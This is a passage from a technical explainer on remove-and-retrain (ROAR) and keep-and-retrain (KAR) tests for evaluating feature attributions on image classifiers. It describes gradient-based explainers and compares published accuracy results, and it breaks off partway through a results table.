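# Remove-and-retrain evaluation of feature attributions: scoring explanations by highest-first and lowest-first occlusion

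## Why explanations are tested by hiding features and retraining

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a model's input mattered to a single decision. To check these scores with a remove-and-retrain test, the tester hides the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring parts of every example in a data set, trains a new model on the altered examples, and judges the scores by the new model's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two basic versions. ROAR (Remove And Retrain) hides the highest-scoring parts, and KAR (Keep And Retrain) hides the lowest-scoring ones.

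ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image classifier, usually trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It computes one score per class for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and picks the class with the highest score. If it labels a picture of a gazelle "gazelle", an attribution for that decision gives a number to each of the 50,176 pixels, and people usually display the numbers as a heatmap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of input xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input that stands for absence, such as a black image. The scored parts are called features, and they can be pixels in an image, word tokens in a text or columns in a table. A method that computes the scores is an explainer, and the network whose decision it accounts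 for is the explained model.

The correct heatmap for the gazelle is unknown. Hooker and colleagues point out that if anyone knew what mattered to the model, nobody would need to estimate it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "paradox of explanation evaluation". Human judgement is a poor substitute. One can draw a box around the animal and count how much of the attribution falls inside, but the network may be using something else. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a cabbage butterfly whose heatmap also picks out the leaf. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a handwritten 3 for which part of the evidence is the absence of a stroke. Ordinary photographs come without a ground truth, though purpose-built data can supply one, as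 in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020).

The question matters more because explainers disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

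### The explainers

Eight explainers appear repeatedly in the evidence on these tests. All use the gradient, which is the derivative of the class score and takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

- The input gradient is the derivative with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score of the class: how fast the gazelle score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took its absolute value and kept the largest over a pixel's three colour channels.
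- Gradient times Input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value. In a linear model the product is exactly the pixel's share of the score. But a pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so where black is coded as 0 a black ball can never show up, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled: aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness.
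- Guided Backprop, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass at every ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. It discards any negative gradient that arrives there, so the result is no longer a true gradient.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting heatmaps. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because derivatives can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person.
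- SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy heatmap before averaging.
- VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy heatmaps instead of their mean.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the maps up, and sets negative totals to zero.

A one-variable function from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gradient and Gradient times Input both assign the feature zero, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, to get an attribution of 1. Cai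 and colleagues describe Gradient times Input as Integrated Gradients with a single sample point on the path.

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are wrappers that can each average over heatmaps from the input gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are closely related because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. When the noisy gradients average to nearly zero, as Hooker and colleagues found for many images, the two produce almost the same ranking.

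Only some of these scores are signed. The raw input gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and plain SmoothGrad can be positive or negative. So can Guided Backprop, despite its rule, because the last step back to the pixels runs through the first layer's weights, which take both signs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give only magnitudes, so a strongly negative gradient gets a high score. Grad-CAM has no negative scores either, but it sets negative totals to zero, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that leaving out this step raised the error in locating objects by 15.3%, and interprets the negative values as confusion between several classes in one picture.

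The meaning of a negative attribution depends on the method. In Integrated Gradients it means that moving the pixel away from the baseline lowered the class score, whereas in an input gradient it means only that brightening the pixel would lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background, even though the ball's pixels are evidence for "ball" in both cases.

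### Tests that leave the model alone

The older way to check an attribution alters the input and keeps the explained model as it is. Samek and colleagues set out the recipe. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by attribution. Overwrite the top square with random pixel values, run the network and note the class score; then overwrite the second square as well, and carry on down the ranking. They stopped after 100 squares, 15.7% of the image. Plotted against the number of squares, the score traces a falling curve, and a good ranking makes it fall early. The summary figure is the area over the curve:

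AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images.

They ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three data sets, repeating it ten times to average out the random fill, and used a random ordering of the squares for comparison. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which the same researchers had helped devise, had the largest areas on all three data sets. It explains a classification by distributing the class score back through the layers without using gradients. Later versions of the test use two curves. A deletion curve starts from the whole image and removes the highest-ranked features first, so a small area under it is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a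 large area is good. These inference-time tests are appealing largely because they need no training.

A photograph with a hundred squares of static in it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the score might drop simply because the network had never processed anything like the altered image. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering the data from a fault in the model or the explainer, so they turned to axioms, properties that any explainer ought to have. But Sarpong and Commey argue that every explainer rests on assumptions, and that choosing between two explainers often means choosing which axioms to keep.

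Samek and colleagues' results show a hint of the problem, which is called distribution shift. They used a network trained on images from MIT Places. Gradient heatmaps beat the random ordering, at least initially, on photographs from MIT Places, but did worse than it on photographs from SUN397.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, so the result did not depend on any explanation method. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68% on clean images fell to 0.5%, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures with the same share of pixels missing averaged 63.53% over five runs. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points that the original network had lost. An inference-time test, without retraining, would have counted those 63 points as lost evidence.

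Samek and colleagues compared each curve with the curve for a random ranking. This comparison would cancel the shift if every ranking produced images that differed equally from the training data. But some explainers pick out whole objects and others pick out scattered single pixels, so there is no reason to expect the shift to affect the network equally in both cases.

An artificial data set, also from Hooker and colleagues, shows how far a test without retraining can go astray. Each example has 16 features, generated as

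x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label y = 1 when z > 0.

The vectors a and d are fixed, and a is zero outside its first four entries, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the disturbance η, which is typically about ten times as strong. A least-squares model was fitted, and features were then hidden in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking had put important features first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were hidden and only the four informative ones remained.

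In this example, the 12 features carry no information about the label by themselves, but a least-squares model can use them to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The original model did depend on them, and hiding them broke its predictions. Whether the inference-time test gave the wrong answer depends on whether the question is about that model or about the data.

Researchers still use these curves. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network called Ra-NEM solely to produce rankings that score well on them. Over four image classifiers, its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.374 for Integrated Gradients, and it came first on three of the four. Some of that lead is expected because the training objective and the score are nearly the same quantity, but Ra-NEM also gave the most stable heatmaps under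 small input noise, which it had not been trained to do. The score also depends on the fill value. On one classifier, Ra-NEM got 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, though it stayed ahead of the two other methods in that comparison. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang, who optimised directly for the curve and obtained removal orders that maximise the change in the prediction without reflecting how the model behaves.

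### Information left in the input

Retraining addresses the mismatch by altering the training and test images in the same way, so that the new model can learn to treat the fill value as uninformative. (Other methods keep the explained model and look for more natural fills.) The result measures an explainer's average performance. According to the metric catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, it does not assess the explanation of any one instance. Because the accuracy is that of a new model, it also depends on what information about the label remains in the altered images, whether or not the explained model used it.

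The standard measure of that content is mutual information. Start with the entropy of the label Y, the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the input: H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes, in bits. Two equally likely classes make 1 bit. The mutual information between an input X and the label is the amount by which knowing X reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

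Suppose a data set has 50 gazelle photographs and 50 zebra photographs, and one patch of the picture is dark in 40 of the gazelle photographs and 10 of the zebra ones. The chance of a gazelle is 0.8 if the patch is dark and 0.2 if it is light. In both cases the remaining entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, so the patch carries 0.28 bits of information about the label. Guessing from the patch alone gives 80% accuracy. If a second patch is an exact copy of the first, the pair still carries 0.28 bits, and hiding only one of them removes no information about the label.

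Cai and colleagues write N for the full set of features, S for the most important ones, which an explainer should rank highest, and y for the label. I(N∖S; y) is then the information about the label that survives when S is hidden, the residual information. (Their logarithms have the number of classes as the base, which changes only the unit.)

A retrained model's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much information about the class remains in the input. By Fano's inequality, a model can have an error rate e on C equally frequent classes only if the input carries at least log₂ C − h(e) − e log₂(C − 1) bits about the class, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For the ImageNet pictures with 90% of their pixels hidden, e is 0.3647 and C is 1,000, so at least 5.4 of the 9.97 bits that identify the class remain. Accuracy doesn't give an upper bound, because when a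 retrained network does badly, the information may be gone or the network may have failed to find it.

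## Highest-first removal: the ROAR procedure and its first results

ROAR hides the pixels each explainer ranks highest, retrains networks on the modified images, and ranks the explainers by the resulting accuracy, with the lowest accuracy being best. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) set out the procedure for images in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early version of their benchmark paper.

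1. Train a network on the unaltered training images and save its weights. This is the explained model.
2. With the saved weights, compute an attribution for every pixel of every training image and every test image. The attribution explains the class that the network predicts. More exactly, it explains that class's score before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities.
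3. Within each image, rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
4. Choose a removal fraction t. In each image, overwrite the top fraction t of the pixels with the mean colour, taking the mean of the red, green and blue channels separately. Leave the correct label attached to the image.
5. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
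6. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 from several random starting points and average the accuracies. Then go back to step 4 with another value of t. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
8. Put two control rankings, a random one and an edge detector, through steps 4 to 7, and compare the explainers with them at the same t.

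ROAR computes the ranking from the original network's attributions and does not recompute it from the retrained networks. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore hides the same first tenth of the pixels plus the next fifth in the ranking.

A(g, t) is the average test accuracy after hiding the top fraction t of pixels as ranked by explainer g. At a given t, the explainer with the lowest A(g, t) ranks first, and g beats chance if A(g, t) < A(random, t). Comparisons across different values of t mean little. At t = 0, the accuracy differs from the original only by the ordinary variation between training runs, and at t = 1, every image is blank, so no network can learn anything from them. Between these extremes, nobody knows how fast a perfect ranking would lower the accuracy, because that depends on how the information is spread over the pixels.

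The two controls do not use the explained model. The random control hides a share t of each image's pixels, chosen at random. The second control ranks pixels with a Sobel filter, a small fixed grid of whole-number weights that gives a large output wherever brightness changes sharply, so edges are hidden first. Hooker and colleagues treat both as baselines that an explainer should beat, because it has access to the network's weights and they do not. The edge filter is a sensible control because some explainers are close to being edge detectors. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, cite a proof that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs low-level image features such as edges.

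### Which label, and which images

The attribution in step 2 explains the original network's prediction, even when it is wrong, but in steps 5 and 6 the tester trains and tests the new network against the correct label. If the original network mistakes a gazelle for an impala, the tester hides the pixels that scored highest for "impala" and then trains the new network to label the remaining image "gazelle".

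Explaining the correct label in every case can spoil the test. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when an explainer receives the true label, a fixed share of the features can predict that label better than all the features together. Suppose, for example, that a set of gazelle and zebra photographs contains no clue to the animal, so no network can exceed 50% accuracy. An explainer that always ranks the left half first for gazelles and the right half first for zebras would produce gazelle pictures with a grey left half and zebra pictures with a grey right half. A network retrained on these pictures would reach 100%. In ROAR, this label leak raises the accuracy and makes the explainer look worse than it is.

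Explaining the predicted label avoids this leak. The network computes its prediction from the image, so an attribution for that prediction depends only on the image and cannot add information about the true label. The shape of the hidden region can still reveal the prediction, which is usually correct.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) gives pseudo-code for ROAR in which the main addition to the older inference-time tests is the altered training set. The tester still has to alter the test images as well. Hooker and colleagues require an uninformative fill value to occur in the training data and be independent of the label, and this condition can hold only for the kind of image the network trained on. Testing a network on clean photographs after training it on images that were 90% grey would create a new mismatch, and it would also restore the pixels whose absence the tester wants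 to measure.

The same goes for a validation set if the tester uses one to decide when to stop training. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which applies ROAR to texts from the European Court of Human Rights, scores the features of the training, validation and test sets.

### A data set with a known answer

In the artificial data set of 16 features, x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, the correct ranking is known and puts the four features that contain the signal z first. Hooker and colleagues drew z, η and ε from standard normal distributions, and compared the correct ranking with its reverse, the worst possible order, and with a random one.

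A rough calculation shows how much retraining changes the result for the reversed ranking. Let the four nonzero entries of a be 1, let every entry of d be 1 except for a single −1 among the first four, and let ε be independent from feature to feature. The best linear rule gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = aᵢ − (a·d / |d|²) dᵢ.

Here a·d is 2 and |d|² is 16, so three of the informative features get a weight of 7/8, the fourth gets 9/8, and each of the 12 uninformative features gets −1/8. With these weights the η terms cancel, and the rule is right about 85% of the time.

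The reversed ranking has hidden all 12 uninformative features once 75% of the features are removed. The old weights on the other four then no longer cancel η. The sum contains 1.5η against a signal of only 0.375z, and accuracy drops to about 58%. Refitting the rule to the four remaining features changes the weights to ½, ½, ½ and 3/2. The η terms cancel again, and accuracy is about 83%, close to where it started.

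With the correct ranking, retrained accuracy in the same example is still about 74% when one informative feature is left, and it drops to 50%, which is chance, when that feature is removed at 25% removal. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), which reuses the data set, notes that the four informative features partly duplicate one another, which helps explain why accuracy falls slowly at first. With the reversed ranking, retrained accuracy is still about 85% at 25% removal. Without retraining, it is already down to about 69% at that point, which a tester would take as a sign that the reversed ranking has some merit.

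A random ranking falls in between, and its result depends a good deal on luck. Even removing 75% of the features eliminates all four informative ones only 27% of the time.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) adds evidence from real networks by comparing accuracy after hiding high-scoring pixels with accuracy after hiding low-scoring ones. Without retraining, the result depended on the type of network. Among ResNets, gradients ranked the useful pixels first only in networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes designed to mislead a network. Among simpler, fully connected networks, gradients seemed to rank the useful pixels first with both ordinary and adversarial training. The researchers suspected that the images had moved away from the training data by different amounts in different cases, and they kept the retraining.

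### Results on photographs

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on three image datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet. Food-101 contains 75,750 training and 25,250 test photographs of 101 dishes, and Birdsnap contains 47,386 training and 2,443 test photographs of 500 bird species. Both the explained model and the retrained model were ResNet-50s. They used 25 steps from a black image for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies of each image for SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They hid individual pixels instead of patches.

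The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, after hiding the top 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for the explainer.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
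| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad, input gradient | 70.10 | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 69.77 | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop | 64.93 | 69.19 | 47.71 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, input gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Integrated Gradients | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Guided Backprop | 15.53 | 24.95 | 5.21 |
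| VarGrad, input gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |
| VarGrad, Integrated Gradients | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |
| VarGrad, Guided Backprop | 14.93 | 23.88 | 5.20 |

The three basic explainers did worse than both random pixel selection and the edge filter on every dataset. They trailed random selection by 3 to 7 points on ImageNet and by 18 to 22 on Birdsnap. Although their formulas differ, their results were similar, with the best and worst 3.6 points apart on ImageNet and about 5 apart on Food-101.

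Training noise does not explain these gaps. Hooker and colleagues ran the random control twice with 90% of the pixels hidden, once for each removal order, and the two averages differed by 0.07 points on ImageNet, 0.24 on Food-101 and 0.88 on Birdsnap.

According to the text of the ROAR paper, the three basic attribution methods did worse than random at every removal fraction. In the reported accuracies, however, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random at t = 0.1 on all three datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy was 72.29% with Guided Backprop and 72.65% with random removal, where lower is better. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random at all five fractions.

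Plain SmoothGrad takes 15 times as much computation as a single heatmap, and it did not improve the results of two of the three basic explainers at t = 0.9. Averaging input gradients raised the ImageNet accuracy from 66.75% to 70.10%, a worse result. On Birdsnap, accuracy with half of every picture hidden according to SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was 66.65%, the same as with nothing hidden. SmoothGrad did improve Guided Backprop's score at every fraction on all three collections, by 12 points on Birdsnap at t = 0.9, but even then it remained worse than random.

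SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad always beat random removal, mostly by a wide margin. VarGrad with the input gradient lowered ImageNet accuracy to 10.41%, 53 points below the random control. On Birdsnap, hiding the 10% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop left accuracy at 38.80%, about the same as hiding 90% at random. Squaring a single heatmap without averaging, which affects the pixel ranking only by removing signs, made the basic explainers slightly better than random, so most of the gain requires both squaring and averaging.

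The input gradient was the best heatmap to square and average on ImageNet and Food-101, but Guided Backprop was best on Birdsnap. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad usually gave accuracies within a few percentage points of each other. An exception was Food-101 at t = 0.7, where accuracy was 38.88% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 52.05% for VarGrad when both were applied to the input gradient.

The measured advantage over random also depends on t. On Food-101, SmoothGrad-Squared with the input gradient led random by 1.4 points at t = 0.1, 11 points at t = 0.5 and 60 points at t = 0.9.

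The area under the accuracy curve, with straight lines joining the measured points, can be used to avoid choosing a single t. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for tabular data. For the ImageNet figures, dividing the area from t = 0 to 0.9 by 0.9 gives an average accuracy of 69.5% for random pixels, 72.1% for Integrated Gradients and 45.1% for VarGrad with the input gradient. The three rank in the same order as at t = 0.9, but VarGrad's lead over random shrinks from 53 points to 24.

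The random control is a better baseline than accuracy on clean images. In the published results, no altered version of ImageNet gave more than 73.96% accuracy in either removal order, even with only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels hidden. Accuracy therefore fell by nearly three points even in the best case. Part of this loss may come from how the images were prepared, since Hooker and colleagues applied the fixed resizing and cropping normally reserved for test images to the training images before ranking the pixels. Whatever its cause, the loss also affects the random control, so it cancels out when a ranking is compared with that control.

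### What a drop in accuracy means

The accuracy in step 6 comes from a different network than the one the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it by going through the possible outcomes.

If accuracy drops, especially if it drops more than when random pixels are hidden, they think the hidden inputs were very likely informative to the original model. They count this as good evidence for the explainer.

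*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* gives two possible causes when accuracy does not drop after retraining. The first is that the hidden inputs were of no use to the model, which includes inputs with information the model cannot exploit. For example, if the label is 1 whenever a feature is either very large or very small, a linear model cannot use that feature before or after retraining. Hiding it leaves accuracy unchanged, and the paper considers this ROAR working as intended. The second possible cause is redundancy, where the remaining inputs contain the same information as the hidden ones.

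High accuracy after retraining is much stronger evidence about the data than about the explainer. The 68.20% for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet shows that a retrained network can classify most of the images from the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels. The original network may still have used the other nine tenths, because the new network may have learned to use pixels that the original did not. Hooker and colleagues conclude from the comparison with random pixels that the basic heatmaps are no better than random rankings. Cai and colleagues dispute this and attribute the result mostly to pixels with large negative scores, which highest-first removal leaves in the image.

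A drop in accuracy shows that the ranking found pixels that matter for the task, but not necessarily that the original network relied on them. Someone who cut the bird out of every photograph by hand, without looking at the network, would probably lower accuracy a lot too. Khakzar and colleagues describe ROAR similarly, as a check on whether the highlighted features are important over the entire data set for a model to learn.

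Hooker and colleagues advise against using the standard procedure on a decision stump, which predicts without using some of its inputs. If the unused inputs duplicate those it uses, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible ranking. To avoid this, the tester would have to recompute the attributions after each retraining. They judged this unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiments were too large for it anyway.

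### The cost, and later runs on smaller data

Hooker and colleagues report evaluating 18 estimators: the basic explainers, the averaged versions of each, and squared versions. They used three data sets, five removal fractions and both removal orders (they also ran KAR), which produced 3 × 18 × 5 × 2 = 540 altered data sets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Half of these were for ROAR, and 450 of the ROAR runs used ImageNet. Following the full ROAR protocol for just one explainer and both controls on a single data set requires training 75 networks.

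ROAR also requires computing more heatmaps than an inference-time test does, because it needs them for the training images as well as the test images. An inference-time test needs them only for the test images, or a sample of those. SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients takes 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet. The tester computes the heatmaps only once, since the same ranking is used for every value of t.

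Few have repeated the experiment at that size. Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR only on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, though they also ran their inference-time test on ImageNet. They used ROAR partly to tune their own explainer, which switches off the neurons that contribute least to a prediction before it computes the gradient. Switching off more neurons improved the ROAR result up to a point, but switching off 95% made it worse again.

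Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10 because it requires so much computation. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until they had hidden 70% of the pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also used ROAR on CIFAR-10, to compare a new variant of Integrated Gradients with other explainers. Hiding the half of the pixels that the new variant ranked highest reduced accuracy to about 30%, the lowest among the explainers compared. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model, but note that the computation it requires has kept it to small experiments.

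Retraining takes far less compute on tabular data, but users sometimes change the procedure. *AGOP-IxG* ran ROAR on census records with 104 columns and credit records with 23. It averaged the attributions over all training rows to get a single ranking of the columns, then replaced the same top columns with their training means in every row. The pattern of hidden features is therefore identical for every example and carries no information about the label. The result also evaluates only the average ranking, so an explainer that was right about individual rows could score the same as one that was right only on average.

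Cai and colleagues provide the closest check on the original finding. They hid 90% of the pixels in images from three small data sets, using a different network for each, and averaged the results over five runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL10 contains photographs in ten classes at a higher resolution than CIFAR-10.

| Ranking | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 99.04 | 94.43 | 80.91 |
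| Random | 78.62 | 63.34 | 60.19 |
| Input gradient | 88.93 | 74.05 | 62.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 84.16 | 65.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 79.54 | 60.66 |

Removing the pixels that each explainer ranked highest again left more accuracy than removing random pixels, but on STL10 the half-point gap between Integrated Gradients and random removal was smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs (0.83). The order of the explainers also changed between datasets, with Integrated Gradients first of the three on STL10 and last on MNIST. On MNIST, the retrained networks still classified 97% of the digits correctly from the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients had ranked lowest.

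## Lowest-first removal and scores that combine both orders

KAR (Keep And Retrain) trains a network on the highest-ranked pixels, the ones a heatmap highlights, which ROAR never does. Hooker and colleagues ran KAR alongside ROAR and had a low opinion of it, but Cai and colleagues, who abbreviate it as KEAR, consider it more reliable than ROAR.

Lowest-first removal follows the steps of ROAR, except that the tester overwrites the lowest-ranked fraction t of the pixels in each image instead of the highest-ranked, and high accuracy after retraining counts as good. Let K(g, t) be the average test accuracy for explainer g. The explainer with the highest K(g, t) ranks first, and g beats chance if K(g, t) is above the accuracy for random removal at the same t.

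At t = 0.9, KAR trains on the tenth of the pixels with the highest attributions and ROAR on the tenth with the lowest. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 5,000 pixels from either end, and neither test uses the 40,000 in between. KAR on a ranking is the same experiment as ROAR on that ranking turned upside down. A random ranking turned upside down is still random, so one set of control networks serves both tests. (Hooker and colleagues label their KAR results by the share kept, so "10% kept" in their tables pairs with "90% removed".)

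A good KAR result means that the top-ranked features are enough to classify the images, though the others may also be useful. Suppose an explainer marks only the head and horns of each gazelle. If those pixels identify the animal, KAR accuracy will be high. ROAR hides them but leaves the legs and flanks, from which a new network may still recognise a gazelle. If it does, the explainer's ROAR result will be worse. Cai and colleagues say that an explainer does well under ROAR only if it finds all the features relevant to the task, whereas under KAR it has to find features that influence the model's decisions.

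The second half of that claim slightly overstates the case for KAR. Its accuracy also comes from a new network trained on the correct labels, so a ranking can score well even if it ignores the explained model. For example, the Sobel edge filter beat random pixels under KAR on all three of Hooker and colleagues' data sets, by 2 points on ImageNet and nearly 8 on Birdsnap.

A perfect ranking can get a poor KAR score when t is high enough to split up features that work together. In the artificial data set of 16 features, with the same example values as before, keeping the four informative features gives about 83% accuracy. Keeping just one of them gives about 53%, because the disturbance η obscures the signal. Keeping two gives about 80% if η enters them with opposite signs, because adding them then cancels it, but about 53% if the signs are the same.

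KAR accuracy can also be too high, because a new model can learn the explained model's prediction from the shape of the kept region, whatever its pixels contain. To prevent this, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes Eval-X, which trains an evaluator on inputs with features hidden at random, independently of the input, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the class during training. The tester then uses this evaluator to judge an explainer's selections.

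### Whether KAR separates explainers

Hooker and colleagues judged that KAR distinguishes between explainers far less well than ROAR. In the early version of their paper, the best and worst explainers on ImageNet were 7.08 points apart under KAR at t = 0.9 and 59.6 points apart under ROAR. They concluded that it is easier to identify features worth keeping than features whose removal does the most damage.

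Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixes the signed scores of the basic explainers with the magnitudes from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Under ROAR, only the signed rankings leave pixels with large negative scores in the image. In their view, much of the 60-point range comes from the gap between these two groups, which makes KAR look weak.

Hooker and colleagues published accuracies that can be used to check this. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy at t = 0.9 for the three basic explainers, for the six versions of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and for all nine together.

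| Explainers | Test | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three basic (signed) | ROAR | 3.63 | 5.18 | 4.22 |
| Three basic (signed) | KAR | 3.40 | 5.04 | 5.13 |
| Six squared or variance (unsigned) | ROAR | 19.00 | 19.47 | 11.23 |
| Six squared or variance (unsigned) | KAR | 14.17 | 7.16 | 8.13 |
| All nine | ROAR | 59.97 | 72.53 | 55.10 |
| All nine | KAR | 17.65 | 15.27 | 14.88 |

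Among the signed explainers, results vary about as widely under KAR as under ROAR, which supports the reply. But among the unsigned explainers, where sign is not a factor, the range is still wider under ROAR. The ImageNet range of 14.17 under KAR also depends on one outlier, 53.38% for VarGrad with the input gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared, which produces nearly the same ranking, got 63.25%. Without the outlier, the range is 5.46.

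Some of the remaining difference arises because an explainer can beat random by less under KAR than under ROAR. On ImageNet, accuracy is 63.60% with random pixels and 76.68% with intact pictures, so an explainer can beat random by at most 13 points under KAR, compared with 63 under ROAR. But a range in percentage points is a poor measure of how well a test discriminates. It is better to compare the gap between two explainers with the variation between training runs.

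The ranking of the explainers changed more than the range did. All three basic explainers lost to random pixels under ROAR at t = 0.9 but beat them under KAR, by 4 to 7 points on ImageNet, 9 to 14 on Food-101 and 20 to 25 on Birdsnap. The explainers that won under ROAR did badly under KAR on ImageNet, where four of the six unsigned versions scored below random, perhaps because a random tenth of the pixels samples the entire scene.

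For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, the top tenth of the pixels gave 70.38%, the bottom tenth 68.20% and a random tenth about 63.6%. Both ends of the ranking were more useful than random pixels. The bottom end contains the large negative scores, which belong to pixels that the explained model responds to.

### Both tests on the same three explainers

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) ran KAR and ROAR under identical conditions, using only signed rankings. The table gives accuracy in per cent at t = 0.9, with standard deviations over five runs. The last column is KAR accuracy minus ROAR accuracy.

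| Data set | Ranking | KAR (top 10% kept) | ROAR (bottom 10% kept) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.62 ± 0.29 | 78.62 ± 0.29 | 0 |
| MNIST | Input gradient | 94.38 ± 0.14 | 88.93 ± 0.26 | 5.45 |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 97.34 ± 0.17 | 89.30 ± 0.64 | 8.04 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 98.99 ± 0.04 | 97.02 ± 0.13 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.34 ± 1.79 | 63.34 ± 1.79 | 0 |
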